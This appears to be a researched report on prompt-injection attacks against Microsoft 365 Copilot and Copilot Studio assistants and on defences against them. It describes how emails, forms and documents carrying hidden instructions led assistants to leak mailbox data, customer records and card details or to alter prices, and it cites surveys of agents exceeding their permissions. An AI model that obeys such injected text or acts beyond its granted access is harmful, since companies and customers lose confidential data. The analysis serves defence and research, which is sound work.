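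The respondents' answers are partly guesses. Only 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to AI agents, and 44% had little or no confidence. People who can't see what their agents do may report too few violations. Forty-seven percent reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. That figure is harder to dismiss, though organizations may differ in what they call an incident.

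Other vendors have backed similar research. The Cloud Security Alliance ran two surveys in January 2026, one that Token Security paid for and one for Aembit. The alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026) describes the Aembit survey. According to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*, the research firm EMA carried out a study that Cequence publicized.

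| Vendor involved | Responses | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity | 445 | 53% had agents that exceed permissions occasionally or sometimes |
| Token Security | 418 | 82% had AI agents they hadn't known about |
| Aembit | 228 | 74% said agents often get more access than they need |
| Cequence | 202 | 65% had an agent act outside its intended scope |

The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all four vendors sell security products and benefit from alarming answers. Zenity has openly recommended that security leaders use its survey to argue for more spending on agent security.

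The EMA study is the most useful for Kliger's original argument because it covers how companies give agents access. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that nearly 11% give an agent the full permissions of whoever deployed it, which closely resembles maker credentials. Only about a third limit each agent to what its task requires, yet 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents didn't have too much access. This gap supports Kliger's view that companies underestimate the problem. The 11% figure also suggests that only a minority of companies copy the deployer's full permissions as their usual approach.

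The closest comparison for Zenity's count of assistants comes from Rencore, another software vendor. In Microsoft customers with at least 5,000 user accounts, Rencore's scans typically find more than a thousand Copilot Studio agents after a year. Zenity's average of 2,600 is therefore believable for very large companies that use several platforms, although Zenity reported it less than a year after Copilot Studio's launch.

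## What have attacks on Copilot and Copilot Studio shown?

Researchers have repeatedly made Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio assistants give company data to an outsider. In some attacks, the victim only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question. Almost all of the attacks were tests by security companies, and no one has confirmed that any stole data from a real customer.

### Why an assistant can be turned against its user

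The attacks rely on prompt injection. When an employee asks a question, the assistant searches for relevant emails and documents and adds them to the language model's input. The model cannot reliably distinguish the user's request from an instruction that a stranger wrote in an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) contrasts prompt injection with older attacks on databases, which programmers can prevent by checking that input has the expected form. Ordinary language has no fixed form, so a filter can only estimate which sentences are hostile.

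An injection is direct when the attacker types to the assistant, and indirect when the attacker hides instructions in something the assistant will read. The indirect kind is more worrying for a company because the attacker doesn't need an account and can just email an employee.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) names three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Microsoft 365 Copilot meets the first two by design because it reads an employee's mail. A maker can give a custom assistant all three by connecting it to a customer database and a mailbox. An attack can therefore succeed even if nobody has shared the assistant too widely.

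### The two Black Hat talks

Michael Bargury gave two talks at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, the first about Copilot Studio. According to Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024), Bargury, like Kliger, criticized missing logins and the use of maker credentials. A maker who wanted an assistant to use public SharePoint sites, where companies store and share files, could also give it access to a private one.

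Bargury's team found tens of thousands of open bots. Microsoft had just reported that 50,000 organizations had used Copilot Studio, so that is very roughly one open bot per organization. Dark Reading gives no figure for how many held anything confidential.

This talk supports Kliger's original warning most directly, because it was mainly about defaults and makers' mistakes. It is also the more dated of the two. Bargury said Microsoft had already fixed the issues and given administrators new controls, such as a way to stop employees from creating public bots. His list of 15 issues contains some near-duplicates, including two entries for oversharing sensitive data.

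The second talk, a day later, was about Microsoft 365 Copilot. Bargury showed five attacks, which differed mainly in whether the attacker already controlled an employee's account.

| What the attacker could do | Compromised account needed? |
|---|---|
| Find sensitive company information quickly | Yes |
| Send many emails in the victim's writing style | Yes |
| Have Copilot present the attacker's bank details as a supplier's | No |
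| Have Copilot direct an employee to a phishing site | No |
| Get a limited hint about whether a company's earnings would be good or bad | No |

The table draws on Lazzaro's *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'* (2024) and on *Microsoft's AI Can Be Turned Into an Automated Phishing Machine* (2024), which describes the earnings attack.

Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024) reports that Phillip Misner, Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response, replied that abusing AI after a compromise is similar to other post-compromise techniques. This is mostly right for the first two attacks. An intruder in someone's mailbox could always read the mail and write to colleagues, although Copilot makes both much faster. Bargury said it could produce hundreds of convincing emails in minutes, while a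 hacker might spend days on one. But Misner's reply doesn't address the other three attacks, in which the attacker started without an account.

Lazzaro also reports that Bargury got Copilot to reveal information the user had no permission to view. That would contradict Microsoft's assurance that Copilot respects permissions. The best-documented later attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, however, exposed only data that the victim could already open.

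### Does one email give an outsider complete control?

Bargury called the attacks from outside "remote copilot execution", a play on remote code execution, in which an intruder runs a program on someone else's computer. Kliger uses Bargury's term and says that a single email or invitation gives an outsider complete control of the assistant.

The 2024 demonstrations showed less than that. An outsider could influence what Copilot told an employee who happened to ask about the right subject, but the employee still had to pay the wrong account or visit the phishing site. Bargury told Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, that he could manipulate every action Copilot performed for its user, but Copilot could perform few actions at the time. Even in the 2025 version that Reddy and Gujral describe, Copilot couldn't send an email on its own.

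Other researchers have since found attacks closer to what Kliger described. The best-known case is EchoLeak, which Aim Security, an AI security company, found in January 2025. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in a public catalogue of software flaws. The attacker sent the victim an email. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, data left the company when the victim asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, such as leaves of absence. The victim didn't have to open the email.

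Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical and fixed it on its own servers in May 2025. It has since said the flaw let an attacker take "limited data to which the victim already has access", and only under certain conditions. Reddy and Gujral call the same flaw "full privilege escalation". Both descriptions are defensible, because the victim could already read the data but the attacker couldn't. Still, an executive's mailbox is a lot for an outsider to gain access to.

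Researchers published several more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026. The table compares them with EchoLeak and an earlier flaw that *Trust No AI* (2024) describes.

| Attack | What the victim had to do | What the outsider could get |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw found in February 2024 | Click a link | Sensitive information from the inbox |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Ask about a subject in the email | Internal data available to Copilot |
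| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Click a link | Emails, security codes, meeting details and files |
| ChatMate, August 2026 | Ask about a malicious document | Continuing control of the conversation |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Ask an ordinary work question | Confidential data the victim could open |

ChatMate comes closest to what Kliger described. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) reports that the attacker could send further requests to the victim's Copilot, read the answers and decide what to ask next. Lahav, who works for the data-security company Rubrik, presents this as the first publicly documented attack of its kind. If that is correct, public evidence for "complete control" came about two years after Zenity began using the term "remote copilot execution" in 2024.

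On December 3, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published three flaws known together as ReLeak. The team that found them, now part of the security company Cato Networks, had also found EchoLeak. Each attack began with an email that the victim did not have to open. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Microsoft's defences against prompt injection blocked none of the three. In one attack, Microsoft's servers sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended.

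Part of the reason is that Copilot can do more than it used to. In 2024, Schwartz wrote that copilots don't run code. By 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot did, and one of the ReLeak flaws let an attacker send data out through that feature. Kliger was right that one email can be enough to begin a theft, if the employee later asks Copilot something that leads it to retrieve the email. But his phrase "complete control" overstates most of these attacks, which let the outsider take data but not direct the assistant from one request to the next.

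### Attacks on custom assistants

An attack on a custom assistant may depend even less on an employee, because the assistant's maker can let it act without one. Zenity tested this in 2025 on a copy of a customer-service assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey had built. Microsoft had promoted the original in a video as an example of what Copilot Studio could do.

Sharbat (2025) describes the test for Zenity in *A Copilot Studio Story 2*. The copy accepted email from any sender, could look up customer records in Salesforce and could send email without approval. An outsider's email made it send back an entire internal file listing employees and the customer accounts they handled. Another got dozens of full customer records. Nobody at the company would have had to click or approve anything.

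Sharbat's headline claims go further than the test did. The "full" file had about ten rows, and the "entire" customer database was as many records as fitted into one email. Zenity also attacked its own simplified copy of McKinsey's assistant rather than the original, which used different databases. But Sharbat says the original accepted email from anyone, which was the most important condition for the attack. An attacker could also have repeated the request to get more records.

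Zenity reported the flaw on February 21, 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix on April 24. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Zenity's testing suggested that the fix was mainly a filter that recognized the malicious text. Sharbat warned that other wordings would get past such a filter, but described no successful attack on the fixed version.

*Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports because too many are "overhyped" to make the researchers' company look good. It takes this one seriously because Microsoft did. That is a sensible way to read Zenity's research generally. The article also recommends letting only a limited group build assistants, with oversight before publication. This is stricter than Kliger's advice in BetaNews, which mostly deals with assistants after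 employees have built them.

A later flaw supports Sharbat's warning. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that another security company, Capsule Security, used a form to inject instructions into a Copilot Studio assistant. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) confirms that an attacker without a login could view sensitive information and rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10.

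In December 2025, Tenable, a security company not involved in Zenity's research, tested a travel-booking assistant it had built. Tenable gave the assistant invented customer records and card numbers, along with restrictive instructions. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) reports that a user could get other customers' card details and reduce the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

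The assistant in Tenable's test had the kind of excessive permissions that Kliger warns about. It could read every customer's booking, and a plain request was enough to get several of them. Its permission to edit bookings also covered the price. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes the result to how the assistant interprets instructions, which explains only part of it. Tenable, which sells a product for this problem, chose the permissions itself, so its test doesn't show how often real makers grant similar ones.

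### Whether anyone has stolen data this way

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type, meaning that it worked on a product companies were using. Their timeline records no sign that criminals used it, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers took no sensitive user data.

The 2026 cases are similar. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence of attacks using SearchLeak when the flaw was disclosed. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation of the Copilot Studio form flaw as "none" in January 2026. Cato said it knew of no customers affected by ReLeak.

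This is only moderately reassuring, because a victim might not notice an attack. With EchoLeak, an employee would have seen at most something like a broken image. Microsoft's statement is some evidence, because the company runs the servers and can search its records, but it also has a commercial reason to reassure customers. After researchers reported the flaws, Microsoft also took about two months to fix the one in Zenity's test and about four to fix EchoLeak.

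Severity ratings don't show how dangerous the flaws are either. Varonis, which found the SearchLeak flaw, says in an account on the Cloud Security Alliance's site that Microsoft rated it critical. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, or medium, because the victim had to click a link. Neither rating measures how likely a company is to be attacked.

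### Runtime protection and its limits

Kliger's company, Zenity, now offers runtime protection as its main defense against these attacks. Its version for Copilot Studio entered public preview in September 2025 and works inside each custom assistant. When the assistant is about to use a tool, for example to read a customer database or send an email, the software checks the step and can block it before it finishes. In the replica test, such a check might have caught a customer-service assistant sending a batch of records to an unfamiliar address.

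The Copilot Studio integration would probably not have stopped EchoLeak, because that attack was on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the integration doesn't cover, and the data leaked when the program displayed Copilot's answer. Zenity launched its separate product for Microsoft 365 Copilot in September 2024, a month after Bargury told Schwartz that he knew of nothing companies could use "out of the box" to detect hidden instructions.

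Microsoft has several defences. Prompt Shields, which it introduced in 2024, looks for instructions hidden in a user's request or in retrieved content. Other filters remove suspicious links from answers or restrict which websites an answer can contact. Bargury said his team had found ten security mechanisms inside Microsoft 365 Copilot and that Microsoft was "working really hard". For custom assistants, Microsoft also has Defender's runtime checks.

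There is little evidence on how well these defenses work. EchoLeak and ReLeak got past Microsoft's filters. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* reports that the controls on Copilot Studio detected data leaving but didn't block it, though Adversa AI is another security vendor and was describing other people's research. Researchers also rarely write up attacks that fail, so Microsoft's filters may stop most attempts.

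There is less evidence that Zenity's product works. Its announcement quotes executives from both companies but gives no test results. A buyer would need to know what share of attacks the software blocks and how often it blocks legitimate work. Ideally, an outside team would measure both, using attacks that Zenity hadn't seen.

A filter that stops 99% of malicious emails can still fail against a persistent attacker. If the attacker sends 100 emails with different wording, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The risk of an actual theft is lower, because the assistant would still have to retrieve that email and follow its instructions. But an attacker who learns from each failure would have a better chance of getting one through.

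Limiting permissions reduces what an attacker can take after every filter has failed. In the earlier example, an attacker who hijacked the assistant could reach up to 10,000 files if the assistant ran on its maker's credentials, but only 200, or 98% fewer, if it ran on an ordinary colleague's. A filter would have to stop 98% of otherwise successful attacks to reduce the average loss by as much, and an attack that got through could still reach all 10,000 files. Reddy and Gujral recommend combining narrow permissions with several layers of filtering. Tenable adds that an assistant that must edit records should be able to change only the necessary fields.

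Companies can also limit who may send instructions to an assistant. Sharbat advises makers to list the exact email addresses that can trigger their assistant. This is free and would have made the attack on the replica much harder.

These limits suit custom assistants better than Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is useful largely because it can read its user's mail and files. An executive's Copilot has access to valuable information even if the company has set every permission correctly. Permissions also don't help against Bargury's false bank details, since that attack doesn't need confidential data. An employee can stop it by confirming the account with the supplier before paying.
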